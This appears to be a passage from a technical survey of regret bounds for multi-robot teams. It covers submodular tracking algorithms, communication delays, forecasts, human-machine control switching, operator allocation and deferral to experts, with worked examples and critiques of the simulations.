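Robots that face the same options can learn faster by sharing their results, a setting that theorists call a cooperative bandit. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, a robot working alone has regret of order 316, ignoring constants, so 20 separate robots have a total of about 6,300. If they pool their results immediately, they have 200,000 observations, and their combined regret is of order $\sqrt{10 \times 200{,}000}$, or about 1,400. Pooling works only if each action has the same average loss for every robot. When it does, the other 19 robots can learn from one robot's accident, although several may already have tried the same bad action in the same round.

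Shared knowledge can also make robots interfere with each other. Suppose two robots choose among radio channels that carry 90%, 80% and 20% of messages, and both lose their messages if they pick the same one. If they pool their data and both take the best channel, they deliver nothing. The right benchmark for regret is the best assignment of robots to different channels, which delivers 1.7 messages per round on average.

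Robots that cannot communicate directly can still learn such an assignment from their collisions. Some algorithms make robots collide on purpose, using a collision or its absence to send one bit of information. This does little damage when a collision only means a lost message, but when the options are lanes on a road, a collision is the harm that the designer wanted to avoid.

### Diminishing returns

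Most regret bounds for robot teams concern tasks such as tracking, mapping and monitoring, where the robots' contributions overlap. Suppose one drone can see 6 vehicles and another can see 5, including 3 that the first can also see. Together they see 8, so the second drone contributes 5 vehicles by itself but only 2 once the first is in place. *Bandit Submodular Maximization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable and Partially Observable Environments* (Xu, Lin and Tzoumas, 2023) gives a similar example in which three drones make 6 sightings of only 4 targets.

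Mathematicians call a value function $f$ submodular if an action never adds more to a larger set of actions than to a smaller one. If $f(a \mid S)$ is what action $a$ adds to the set $S$, the condition is

$$f(a \mid S) \;\ge\; f(a \mid S') \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq S'$$

The theorems also require $f$ to be monotone, meaning that an extra action never lowers the team's value. The game with plans A and B is not submodular, because choosing B adds 0 when one robot does it alone but 10 when its partner has already chosen B.

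In a simple method that uses this structure, the robots choose in a fixed order, each taking the action that adds the most value to the choices already made. Suppose drone 1 can watch a harbour with 11 boats or a beach with 10, while drone 2 can reach only the harbour. Drone 1 picks the harbour and drone 2 then adds nothing, so the team sees 11 boats instead of the 21 it would see if drone 1 picked the beach. Fisher and colleagues proved in 1978 that this method, now called Sequential Greedy, always earns at least half of the best joint value if the value function is submodular and monotone, so this example is close to the worst case.

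### Approximate regret

The target is half of the best value because finding the best joint action is too hard for large teams. Twenty robots with 31 possible commands each have about $7 \times 10^{29}$ joint actions. Hedge could in principle treat each of these as a separate option, and its regret bound over 10,000 rounds would be only 586 for a team value between 0 and 1. However, updating $7 \times 10^{29}$ weights every round would take too much computation.

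Knowing the value function in advance does not remove this difficulty. The best fraction that any algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee for all submodular problems is $1-1/e$, or about 0.632, as Sharma, Navsalkar and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Distributed Submodular Coordination with Applications to Multi-Target Tracking with Multiple Robots*. Theorists therefore compare the team with a fraction $\alpha$ of the best value. If $A_t$ is the team's joint action in round $t$ and $A_t^*$ is the best one, the approximate tracking regret is

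$$\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(A_t^*) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(A_t)$$

Suppose the best joint action would track 20 targets in each of 10,000 rounds. A team that tracks 12.64 on average has zero approximate regret at $\alpha = 0.632$, although it makes about 73,600 fewer sightings than the best action would. The bound allows a team to lose about 37% of the best value in every round. Many teams do better than this worst case, so their approximate regret is negative.

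This concession is much more serious when the shortfall is itself a harm. If the drones are warning people of a flood and the best plan would reach all 1,000, a team with no approximate regret may leave 368 without a warning. An ordinary regret bound would be at its most favourable in this case, because the comparator leaves nobody out. The approximate bound offers little protection, because it guarantees a fraction of the gain and does not limit the loss.

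### How individual regret can bound team regret

With diminishing returns, low individual regret does guarantee something useful about the team. Take one round in which the robots' joint action is $A$ and the best is $A^*$. Let $a_i$ and $a_i^*$ be robot $i$'s actions in each, and let $A_{-i}$ be what the other robots did. The proof has four steps:

1. Adding the best actions to what the team did cannot lower the value, so $f(A^*) \le f(A \cup A^*)$.
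2. Because of diminishing returns, the added value is at most the sum of what each best action would add to the other robots' actions, which is $\sum_i f(a_i^* \mid A_{-i})$.
3. If robot $i$ has low regret, then over many rounds $f(a_i^* \mid A_{-i})$ adds up to little more than $f(a_i \mid A_{-i})$, the robot's own contribution.
4. Because the robots' contributions exclude any overlap, they add up to at most $f(A)$.

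With $R_i$ for robot $i$'s regret, summing over rounds gives

$$\sum_{t} f_t(A_t^*) \;\le\; 2 \sum_{t} f_t(A_t) + \sum_i R_i$$

The team therefore earns at least half of the best total, minus half of the robots' combined regret. *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays* (Xu and Tzoumas, 2026) and *Compute-Aware Submodular Online Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Ballotta and colleagues, 2026) both use versions of this argument. If the best joint action changes over time, $R_i$ must be defined as tracking regret.

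A team can have zero regret and still achieve only half of the best possible result. Suppose the harbour and the beach have 10 boats each, drone 1 watches the harbour, and drone 2, which can't reach the beach, is over an empty field. Drone 1 would gain nothing by moving to the beach, and drone 2 would gain nothing by joining drone 1. Both have zero regret, but the team sees 10 boats instead of the 20 it would see if drone 1 watched the beach and drone 2 watched the harbour.

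### Online greedy learning

Sequential Greedy requires the value of each action before the robots move, which is impossible to know when targets move unpredictably. In *Online Submodular Coordination with Bounded Tracking Regret*, Xu, Zhou and Tzoumas (2022) replaced each greedy choice with a learner to get Online Sequential Greedy (OSG). After every round, each robot calculates how much value each of its possible actions would have added to the actions of the robots earlier in the order. It then raises the weights of the better actions, much as Hedge does.

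Two changes let the learner follow a moving optimum. Each round, it redistributes a small part of the total weight equally among all actions, so an action that did badly earlier can recover quickly. It also runs several copies of itself with different learning rates and gives more weight to the copies that earn more reward, since nobody knows in advance how fast the targets will change course.

For $n$ robots, OSG's approximate tracking regret at $\alpha = 1/2$ is of order $\sqrt{nT(\Delta + n)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the total number of times the robots' best actions change. With 20 robots, 10,000 rounds and a contribution of at most 1 per robot per round, the team can earn at most 200,000. If each robot's best action changes 10 times, the expression is about 6,600, or 3% of that maximum. If an evading target makes every robot's best action change in every round,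 which it can, the expression is about 200,000 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

OSG assumes full feedback. This is reasonable if the robots can see all the targets after each move, since they can then calculate how well any other move would have worked. The assumption fails when cameras have a limited field of view. In 2023, Xu and colleagues therefore introduced Bandit Sequential Greedy (BSG), in which each robot runs a variant of EXP3. The variant adds a small constant to the probability by which EXP3 divides, which keeps the estimates from becoming very large. BSG also has bounded tracking regret, and in the long run it matches the expected performance of Sequential Greedy if the best actions change slowly enough.

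BSG still requires the robots to measure exactly what they achieved. Drones can count the targets in view, but they cannot measure the distance from every target to its nearest drone when some targets are out of view. Similarly, robots would often be unable to count the harm they cause, because a vehicle may injure someone outside its field of view.

The simulations of both algorithms used only two robots, which pursued two targets under OSG and two, three or four under BSG. Some targets followed set paths and others manoeuvred in response to the robots. Xu and colleagues report that the OSG robots tracked their targets closely without any model of how the targets would move. With BSG, the robots sometimes swapped targets so that the faster robot followed the faster target. A team of two is too small to test the most important claim for greedy methods, that they remain practical when exhaustive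 search does not.

### Sparse networks

OSG needs every robot to hear from all the robots before it in the order. *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guaranteed fraction otherwise falls to $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of robots with no direct links among them. If 20 robots form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours, $k$ is 10 and the guarantee is about 9% of the best value.

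Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MA-OSMA, needs only a connected network. Each robot keeps a table of probabilities for every action of every robot. Each round, it draws its own action from the table, exchanges tables with its neighbours and averages them. It then estimates how much each of its own actions would have added to the team's value, and shifts probability towards the better actions.

MA-OSMA also avoids the deadlock at the harbour. It evaluates each action against versions of the team from which some of the other robots have been randomly removed. Drone 1 is sometimes missing from the harbour in these versions, so going there has some value for drone 2. Once drone 2 is likely to be at the harbour, the beach becomes the better choice for drone 1, and the team moves towards seeing all 20 boats.

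The guaranteed fraction depends on the curvature $c$, the largest share of its stand-alone value that any action can lose when all the other actions are also in use. A curvature of 0 means the actions don't overlap, and 1 means some action can become completely redundant. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) improves the fraction again with an algorithm called MA-SPL.

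| Algorithm | Guaranteed fraction | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSG | $1/(1+c)$ | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| MA-OSMA | $(1-e^{-c})/c$ | 1 | 0.787 | 0.632 |
| MA-SPL | $1-c/e$ | 1 | 0.816 | 0.632 |

A sparse network still slows MA-OSMA. Its approximate tracking regret is of order $\sqrt{CT/(1-\beta)}$, where $C$ measures how much the best joint action changes and $\beta$ is close to 1 when averaging spreads information slowly. If every robot averages equally with all the others, $\beta$ is 0. In a ring of 20 where each robot gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, $\beta$ is about 0.967, which makes the bound 5.5 times as large. In a ring of 50, the factor is about 14. MA-OSMA also needs the curvature as an input, and each robot must be able to evaluate actions that it did not take.

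In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 20 robots pursued 30 targets for 2,500 steps. Between 10% and 50% of the targets were evaders that fled at 15 units per second when a robot came within 20 units, a speed the robots could match but not exceed. Averaged over five runs, MA-OSMA had higher utility than OSG and kept more targets within 5 units. MA-OSMA did about as well on a random network with four links per robot as on a complete one, which suggests that the penalty for sparse networks may be smaller in practice than in the bound. The number of targets within 5 units fell over time under every algorithm because the evaders kept getting away.

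### Objectives without diminishing returns

Some tracking tasks do not have strictly diminishing returns. One sensor that measures only the direction of a target cannot locate it, but two in different places can, so the second may add more than the first. Theorists describe such cases with a ratio between 0 and 1, here called $r$. The value an action adds to a small set must be at least $r$ times the value it adds to any larger set. If $r$ is 1, the function is submodular.

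Zhang and colleagues proved that MA-SPL guarantees a fraction $1-e^{-r}$ of the best value in this setting, minus the usual regret term. The fraction is 0.39 when $r$ is 0.5 and less than 0.1 when $r$ is 0.1. In the game with plans A and B, $r$ is 0, so the guarantee is also 0. The guarantee is therefore weakest for teams whose members are useful only together.

MA-SPL requires the value of $r$ as an input, which designers can rarely measure. A second algorithm, MA-MPL, works without $r$ but requires much more computation. Over $T$ rounds, its number of evaluations grows as $T^{5/2}$ instead of $T$. For 10,000 rounds, that is a million times as many evaluations, ignoring constants.

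### Communication delays

An algorithm that computes quickly can still be slow if robots must wait for each other's messages. Xu and Tzoumas calculate that, in the worst case, the time BSG needs to reach good coordination can grow as the fifth power of the team's size, so doubling the team would multiply the time by 32.

In their own algorithm, Distributed Online Greedy (DOG), all robots choose at once. Each robot broadcasts its action, and the others relay it across the network. When the other robots' actions reach it some rounds later, each robot calculates what its own earlier action added and updates its weights as in EXP3. For $n$ robots with $K$ actions each and a longest delay of $d$ rounds, the regret term is of order $n\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ over $T$ rounds. With 20 robots, 31 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 11,100 without delay and 14,100 with a delay of 19 rounds.

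Delay adds fairly little to this bound, but a robot loses more if some team-mates cannot reach it at all, because the bound then includes a further loss in every round for any overlap between its actions and theirs. DOG can draw on distant robots to reduce the overlap, but this slows learning. The comparator is a single fixed joint action, which is a weak standard for moving targets. Xu and Tzoumas offer proofs but no simulation.

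### Forecasts

Sharma and colleagues extended DOG to moving targets with O-DOG, an algorithm that adds forecasts. Before each round, every robot predicts the reward of each of its actions, for example by assuming that targets will keep turning at their current rate. It then acts as though it had observed those rewards. Once it knows the real rewards, it updates its permanent weights using only those, so a bad forecast affects only the round it was made for.

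The regret term becomes $\sqrt{D(\Delta+n)}$, up to logarithms, where $D$ is the sum of the squared errors of all the forecasts and replaces the $nT$ in OSG's bound. When the best action for each of the 20 robots changes in every one of 10,000 rounds, OSG's theorem guarantees nothing. In that case, if each robot's worst forecast error in a round is 0.1, $D$ is 2,000 and the expression is 20,000, or 10% of the most the team could earn. With an error of 0.01, it is 1%. A team can therefore keep up with targets that constantly change course if it can predict them.

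The simulations were much larger than those for OSG and BSG, with 20 robots and 16 targets in one setup, and 50 robots and 40 targets in a larger arena in another. A quarter of the targets fled when a robot came within 20 metres. Sharma and colleagues compared O-DOG with OSG and O-OSG, a version of OSG that uses the same forecasts as O-DOG. The table shows the average distance from each target to the nearest robot over 20 random starts, with a slow radio link.

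| Algorithm | Time between decisions, 20 and 50 robots | Distance, 20 robots | Distance, 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSG | 1.2 s and 3.4 s | 63.5 m | 59.9 m |
| O-OSG | 1.2 s and 3.4 s | 30.9 m | 43.4 m |
| O-DOG, 5 team-mates | 0.3 s and 0.3 s | 22.5 m | 26.3 m |
| O-DOG, 10 team-mates | 0.3 s and 0.3 s | 16.6 m | 19.1 m |

With 20 robots, forecasts account for most of the improvement over OSG, but with 50, faster decisions matter more. OSG and O-OSG pass messages down the whole line before any robot can decide again, and a target fleeing at 12 metres per second covers about 41 metres in 3.4 seconds. O-DOG's robots tracked worse than OSG's when they received no information from each other.

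Sharma and colleagues point out that O-DOG with five team-mates sends about half as many messages per round as O-OSG in the smaller team. But it runs four times as many rounds in the same time, so by the same figures it sends about twice as many messages per second. The higher rate could matter for a team that has to share radio spectrum or stay hidden.

O-DOG also requires full feedback, and its robots always knew where every target was. Sharma and colleagues leave bandit feedback to future work. Even the evading targets followed a fixed rule, so the test did not cover all the ways a forecaster can fail.

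MetaBSG, the algorithm in *Leveraging Untrustworthy Commands for Multi-Robot Coordination in Unpredictable Environments* (2023), uses a bandit learner to choose whether the robots follow commands from outside the team or BSG. It is designed to benefit from good commands while keeping the team's shortfall bounded even if the commands are arbitrarily bad. It must accept or reject the commands for the whole team at once, whereas O-DOG lets each robot use its own forecasts.

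### Teams whose members come and go

Liu and colleagues study teams that robots may join or leave during a mission. They also limit how many actions the robots can evaluate after each round, since a small onboard computer may not have time to check them all. Their algorithm evaluates a random sample of the actions and corrects for the missing results as EXP3 does.

Their bound on approximate regret at $\alpha = 1/2$ has one part that grows with how much the best policy and the team's membership change, and another that grows as the number of evaluations falls. Evaluating a tenth of the actions makes the second part ten times as large, but adjusting the learning rate can hold the increase in the whole bound to a factor of about 3.2 if the first part stays the same. Regret is sublinear only under further limits on how much the team and its best policy change.

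The simulated robots covered a 30-by-30 grid instead of tracking targets. Up to five robots moved for 200 rounds and earned value for each newly covered cell. In one schedule, the team shrank suddenly from five robots to two and later returned to five. With 20 random seeds for each condition, the versions that checked about 10% of the actions had slightly higher average coverage than those that checked all of them, by less than 1.5%.

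This result is weak evidence of how much feedback a learner needs, because the robots had hardly learned anything. At the 10% budget, the randomness of their choices averaged 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means picking every action with equal probability. Robots that move almost at random will cover about the same area no matter how many actions they check.

### Connected machines and unfamiliar team-mates

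The theorems on submodular coordination compare the team with a fraction of the best value because computing the best value is infeasible. For some physical systems, the team can be compared with the best controller itself. In 2021 Sudhakara, Mahajan and colleagues studied networks of machines in which each machine's state affects its neighbours. They assumed linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, which allow engineers to calculate the best controller exactly if they know the system. The learner, which does not know the system, has team regret against that controller of order $n\sqrt{T}$ for $n$ machines, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the team doubles the bound. For an algorithm that treated the team as one large system, the bound would grow faster than the team. The linear model is a strong assumption for vehicles on rough ground, and a quadratic cost is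 unlikely to describe a collision between them.

The robots in all these teams run the same algorithm, but a robot may have to work with machines that another organization built. ROTATE, a training method published in 2025, uses regret to prepare an agent for such partners. The agent's regret with a team-mate is the score that the best partner for that team-mate would achieve, minus the agent's own score. ROTATE alternates between training a new team-mate with which the agent has high regret and training the agent to work with that team-mate.

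Using regret instead of the raw score directs training towards weaknesses the agent can correct. A team-mate that never moves might give every partner a score of 0, so the agent's regret is 0 and there is nothing to learn. If another team-mate always passes on the left, the right partner might score 10 with it while the agent scores 4, leaving a regret of 6 that the agent can reduce. In simulated two-player tasks, agents trained with ROTATE worked better with unseen team-mates than those trained with earlier methods. ROTATE aims for minimax regret, but its search may not find the worst team-mate, so it does not prove a limit on regret with team-mates the search never produced.

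### How simulations compute regret

A simulator can try different actions under exactly the same conditions, which a team in the field cannot do. For two robots with 31 commands each, a computer can check all 961 joint actions in every round and find the best. Five such robots have about 29 million joint actions, and for 20 robots, checking every joint action is impossible.

Researchers can then replace the comparator with Sequential Greedy run with full knowledge of the future, which earns at least half of the best value. If it earns 150 and the learning team earns 120, the best value lies between 150 and 300, so the team's regret is between 30 and 180. ROTATE has a similar difficulty because it has to train the best partner for each team-mate. If the trained partner is worse than the best one, the estimated regret is too low.

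The larger tracking simulations avoid the problem by comparing algorithms with each other. Sharma and colleagues measured distance to the targets, and the tests of MA-OSMA measured utility and distance. These comparisons show which algorithm tracked better, but not how much of the permitted 37% or 50% loss actually occurred, because an algorithm can do much better than another and still be far from the best possible.

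Even an exact calculation of regret depends on where each round starts. In the tracking theorems, the comparator picks the best joint action for the situation the learning team has reached. Suppose a robot chases a decoy for 20 seconds at 16 metres per second and ends up 320 metres from the real targets. No single move can then bring it close to them, so its measured regret in the next round may be small. To measure the full loss from the chase, a researcher would have to rerun the mission from the start under another policy and let the targets react to that policy, as policy regret requires.

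### Harm outside the objective

In the O-DOG simulation, the team's value depended only on how close the robots were to their targets. Two robots could occupy the same point, or fly low over a crowd, without affecting the score. The same is true of the grid task, where value came only from newly covered cells. A team could have zero regret in either simulation and still do any amount of harm that the objective doesn't measure.

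The theorems would no longer apply if harm were subtracted from the objective, because they require that an extra action never lowers the team's value. If a tenth drone would find 0.2 more targets on average but do 0.5 units of harm, launching it lowers the team's value by 0.3. The step in the proof that adds the best actions to the team's own actions is then invalid. A designer could keep the tracking objective and limit harm separately, as in the proofs for budgets, but none of the submodular algorithms described here includes such a limit.

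A simulator can also count harm separately without changing the objective. For example, it could record each time two robots come within a metre of each other, or each flight over a building. But it can count only the kinds of harm that its programmers included. If they did not model a drone's rotor failing or its camera mistaking a person for a post, the simulation will not predict the harm those failures cause in the field.

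## Proofs and simulations for machines that share control with people

A person who can take over from a machine may prevent harm that the machine's own objective leaves out. In the proofs about irreversible mistakes, the learner had a mentor who reliably avoided disaster. A real operator makes mistakes, has other work to do, and may drive better than the machine in some situations and worse in others. A team that includes such a person has to learn when the benefits of a handover outweigh its drawbacks.

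### Learning when to switch

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, a paper later retitled *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, described this problem as a decision process with two layers. In the switching layer, a policy looks at the current situation and at who was last in control, then gives the next step to the person or the machine. Whoever has control picks an action by their own habits, which the learner does not know. In the environment layer, the world responds to that action, again with probabilities the learner has to discover. Over an episode of $L$ steps, the total cost is

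$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[\, c_e(s_t,a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t,d_{t-1}) \,\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action and $d_t$ the driver in control. The term $c_e$ covers what happens on the road, $c_c$ is the penalty for using the driver's time, and $c_x$ is the penalty for switching drivers, since every handover adds to a person's mental load.

Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each step of a person's time, 1 for each switch of control, and 1 more per step when the machine drives in heavy traffic than when the person does. If heavy traffic fills the last four steps of a trip, handing control to the person avoids a penalty of 4 and adds one of 3. If it fills only the last step, a handover avoids 1 and adds 1.5, so the best policy leaves the machine in control even though it drives worse. The penalties therefore determine how much extra harm the team accepts to spare the operator.

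The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, learns over many episodes. Before each one, it repeats the same procedure:

1. Count how often each driver took each action in each situation, and which situation followed each action.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimated set of probabilities. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.
3. Working backwards from the last step, find the switching policy that would cost least if every probability took its most favourable value within the margins.
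4. Follow that policy for the whole episode and add the results to the counts.

Like LinUCB, the algorithm is optimistic, so it sometimes gives control to a driver it has rarely observed in a given situation to test how well that driver performs.

Regret is the algorithm's expected cost minus that of the best switching policy, which knows both drivers and the environment. For $S$ situations, $A$ actions, $D$ drivers and $T$ steps in all, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues proved that it is at most of order

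$$L\sqrt{ASDT} + LS\sqrt{AT}$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning about the drivers, and the second is the cost of learning about the environment. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that estimates both together, has a bound of order $LS\sqrt{DT}$.

Keeping the two estimates separate does not improve the bound for one team, but it helps when several teams work in similar environments. A car that steers left into a stone hits it whoever is driving, so the teams can pool their data about the road while each keeps its own data about its driver. For $N$ teams, the environment term grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, while UCRL2's whole bound grows with $N$. With the 1,875 situations, 3 actions and 2 drivers in the paper's simulation, the expression for UCRL2-MC is 26% larger than UCRL2's for one team, 57% smaller for ten and 84% smaller for a hundred.

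These bounds are very loose. The simulation with one team lasted 200,000 steps, so total regret cannot exceed 200,000 if each step adds at most 1. The expression for UCRL2-MC comes to about 15 million, even without constants and logarithms.

### The lane-driving simulation

In each episode, the simulated car moved forward ten steps on a three-lane road. Each cell was clear road, grass, a stone or another car, with penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 10 respectively. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues had trained the machine on episodes that began without traffic, where it drove close to optimally. The simulated human driver was a formula that estimated the penalties of the three cells ahead, with random error, and steered toward the lowest estimate. This driver did better than the machine in heavy traffic and worse on empty roads.

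Over 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC learned to use the machine on empty roads and to hand control to the person as traffic increased. It did so more often when human control and switching carried no penalty. Its regret was sublinear and similar to UCRL2's. With ten teams, each pairing the same machine with a different simulated person, UCRL2-MC had much lower regret than UCRL2, as the theory predicts.

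The human alone and the machine alone both had linear regret. The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration, but the comparator also matters. The comparator can use either driver, while each driver alone keeps repeating the same avoidable losses. Suppose the machine's loss is 2 units higher than the best switching policy's in the third of episodes that start in heavy traffic, and no higher in the rest. Its regret grows by an average of about 0.67 per episode and reaches about 13,300 after 20,000 episodes. A simulated driver who cannot learn or hand over control would show linear regret however the episodes went, so the result is not evidence that real drivers fail to improve.

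A collision in this simulation carries a penalty of 10, and the car keeps driving. The model therefore has no traps, although a late handover on a real road can create one.

### Choosing who should help

*Failure is Not an Option* (McGuire, Furlong and colleagues, 2018) simulates a Mars mission in which a robot that fails at navigation, manipulation or sample handling can ask for help from astronauts nearby or controllers on Earth. A learner chooses which person to ask, using a version of LinUCB in which some coefficients are common to all assistants. Its context includes the light level and season, and each person's stress, hours awake and time since their last meal.

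The reward is the benefit of the help divided by its cost. Waking an assistant adds 100 to the cost, and calling one who is in a spacesuit adds 10. If the help has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 3, the reward is 2, but it falls to about 0.06 if the assistant was asleep.

McGuire and colleagues compared this learner with random choice, a fixed table of assistants drawn up in advance, the best fixed table in hindsight, and KLempUCB, a bandit algorithm that ignores context. Over 500 runs per scenario, the contextual learner had the lowest regret. It needed 465 requests to become significantly better than the hindsight table when there were four people to choose from, and 670 when there were 20. The simulated robot asked for help every five minutes, so 465 requests took about 39 hours. A robot that needs help twice a day would take almost eight months to make that many. In one run, the learner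 woke a sleeping astronaut at about the hundredth request. It had not started with a rule against this, so it had to learn from the mistake.

As in the tracking theorems, the comparator started from the circumstances each policy had already produced. The simulated assistants improved with practice, so a policy that gave all the practice to the wrong assistant could later have low regret for choosing that assistant. McGuire and colleagues also state that their method assumes no choice of assistant, however poor, will end the mission.

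### Ordering robots that need attention

An operator who supervises many robots cannot help them all at once. Theorists model this as a restless bandit, in which every option keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to delivery robots that move between waypoints and sometimes get stuck. Only an operator can free a stuck robot, but an operator can also steer a working one. With seven waypoints, each robot has 15 possible states, so ten robots have about $5.8 \times 10^{11}$ joint states, far too many for exact planning.

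The Whittle index avoids the joint problem by assessing each robot separately, with a hypothetical penalty for each minute of an operator's time. A robot's index is the penalty at which helping it now and leaving it alone have the same expected total loss. Operators help the robots with the highest indices.

In one example, three robots are on the last stretch of their routes. Each robot incurs no further loss once it finishes, and a loss incurred one minute later counts for 90% as much.

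| Robot | Situation | Cost per minute while stuck | What an operator can do | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stuck in a pothole | 4 | Free it with a 20% chance each minute | 7.2 |
| B | Stuck because it has lost its position | 2 | Free it with a 90% chance each minute | 16.2 |
| C | Moving, with a 40% chance of getting stuck on a railway crossing in the next minute | 40 | Get it across, or free it, for certain | 22.5 |

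For A and B, the index is 9 × the cost per minute × the chance of success. For C, it is 22.5, the operator's price at which helping and not helping cost the same. Without help, C has a 40% chance of costing 40 plus the operator's price a minute later, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 0.9 × (40 + 22.5) = 22.5. A single operator should therefore guide C first, then go to B, then A. An operator who helped only stuck robots would ignore C until it was on the railway line, and one who went by the cost of waiting would choose A before B.

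The index makes sense only if raising the penalty for giving help never means that a robot that should be left alone should now get help. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee this, and a designer can check them for each robot separately. The conditions always hold if an operator can drive the robot onward equally well whether or not it is stuck. If an operator can only reset a stuck robot, resets must succeed often enough, at least 14.6% of the time in one of their examples.

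In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy's cost stayed within a factor of 1.13 of the optimum. For fleets of up to 25 robots, where computing the optimum was infeasible, the index policy had a lower cost than the alternatives that finished in time, and helping only stuck robots had the highest. The model assumes that operators are identical and never tire, that all the probabilities are known, and that robots do not affect each other, which is false when a stuck robot blocks the road for the next one.

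*On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2022) removed the need to know the probabilities. Its algorithm samples a set of probabilities from a posterior distribution, computes the indices for that set, follows them for a while and then updates the distribution. When every robot's performance counts, regret for $n$ robots is of order $n^2\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms and the number of states per robot. Bounds for general-purpose algorithms grow exponentially with $n$. For 20 robots with 15 states each, the new bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 90,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

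Regret here is measured against the index policy with known probabilities, which may be well short of optimal. The bound is also an average over the learner's initial beliefs, so it offers little assurance about a kind of robot to which those beliefs gave very low probability.

### People who dislike risk

All the regret bounds for shared control use expected cost, but a person may prefer a slower route that is more predictable. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, research that DARPA funded, modelled a self-driving taxi whose passenger wants to minimize

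$$\text{expected cost} + \theta \times \text{variance of the cost}$$

The taxi is not given $\theta$, the passenger's aversion to risk. In the paper's example, one route has an expected cost of 30 and a variance of 400, while another has an expected cost of 35 and a variance of 100. A passenger with $\theta = 0.01$ prefers the riskier route, which scores 34 against 36. With $\theta = 0.05$, the scores are 50 and 40, so the passenger prefers the safer route. The passenger can override the taxi for a small fee. The taxi can then infer the passenger's type from the override, so the passenger need not intervene again.

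Capponi and colleagues measured regret against a taxi that is given $\theta$ from the start. Their regret is the shortfall on a single trip, not a total that accumulates as the machine learns. In calculations for a small network with three possible values of $\theta$, regret was highest for a taxi that ignored risk, lower for one that planned for the average passenger, and lowest for one that let the passenger override it. Ignoring risk added little regret when the passenger probably had the lowest $\theta$, but a lot when $\theta$ was probably high.

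This ranking is partly built into the method because the score is linear in $\theta$. A taxi that gets no input therefore achieves its best expected score by planning for the average passenger. The calculations show how much regret a wrong assumption can cause, but $\theta$ represents only the passenger's preferences, and the model omits those of a pedestrian who may bear the risk.

### Regret as an emotion

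*Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) uses a model from regret theory in economics, where "regret" is the feeling a person expects to have if the option they rejected turns out better. That expectation is part of how the person makes a single choice. In online learning, regret is a gap between totals over many rounds and does not depend on anyone's feelings. Both differ from the total harm that DARPA wanted to bound.

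Jiang and Wang's robots search an area for objects and must decide whether to trust their own sensors or ask a person. If $p$ is the chance that the robot is right, $m$ the cost of a mistake and $h$ the cost of human help, the robot asks when

$$(1-w(p))\,Q(m-h) \;>\; w(p)\,Q(h)$$

The function $Q$ converts a difference in cost into regret and gives extra weight to large differences. The function $w$ adjusts probabilities to match how people perceive them. Without these distortions, the rule reduces to asking whenever $h$ is less than the expected cost of a mistake.

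As an example, let $Q$ be the square of the difference and leave the probabilities unadjusted. Suppose a mistake costs 30, help costs 3, and the robot is right 95% of the time. The expected cost of a mistake is only 1.5, less than the cost of help, but the regret from not asking is 0.05 × 27², or about 36, compared with 0.95 × 3², or about 9, from asking. The robot therefore asks, much as people buy insurance. If help costs 20 and the robot is right only 25% of the time, asking has the lower expected cost, 20 compared with 22.5. But the regret from asking is 100, compared with 75 from not asking, so the robot gambles and does not ask.

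A machine that avoids the emotion of regret can still accumulate regret in the learning sense. In the insurance case, its loss per round is 1.5 higher than that of a comparator that never asks. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is 15,000 and continues to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The simulation had one person, ten robots, 1,000 cells and 100 objects. Jiang and Wang compared robots that used regret theory with robots that minimized expected cost.

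| Condition | Rule | Objects found | Requests the person served | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors, cheap help | Regret theory | 100% | 970 | 385 |
| Better sensors, cheap help | Expected cost | 66% | 349 | 168 |
| Poor sensors, costly help | Regret theory | 15% | 44 | 58 |
| Poor sensors, costly help | Expected cost | 19% | 134 | 72 |

The perfect result in the first row came from a person checking almost every cell, with about 18 extra requests for each extra object found, even though the system is meant to reduce the person's workload. The preferences came from one experimental subject, and the model assumes the person never makes a detection error.

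### Deferring to experts online

Recent work on deferral covers a simpler decision. For each case, a model either answers or passes the case to an expert, and its choice doesn't affect which case comes next. A drone might do this when classifying objects in images. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Duy, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where the available experts change over time and the learner receives only bandit feedback.

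If consulting an expert carries a fee of 0.1, a correct expert has a scaled loss of about 0.09 and a wrong one a loss of 1. An expert who errs 5% of the time then has an average loss of about 0.14, so the machine should answer by itself if its own error rate is below 14%. To learn these rates, the machine sometimes picks at random among all possible answers and available experts, so some of its answers are deliberate guesses.

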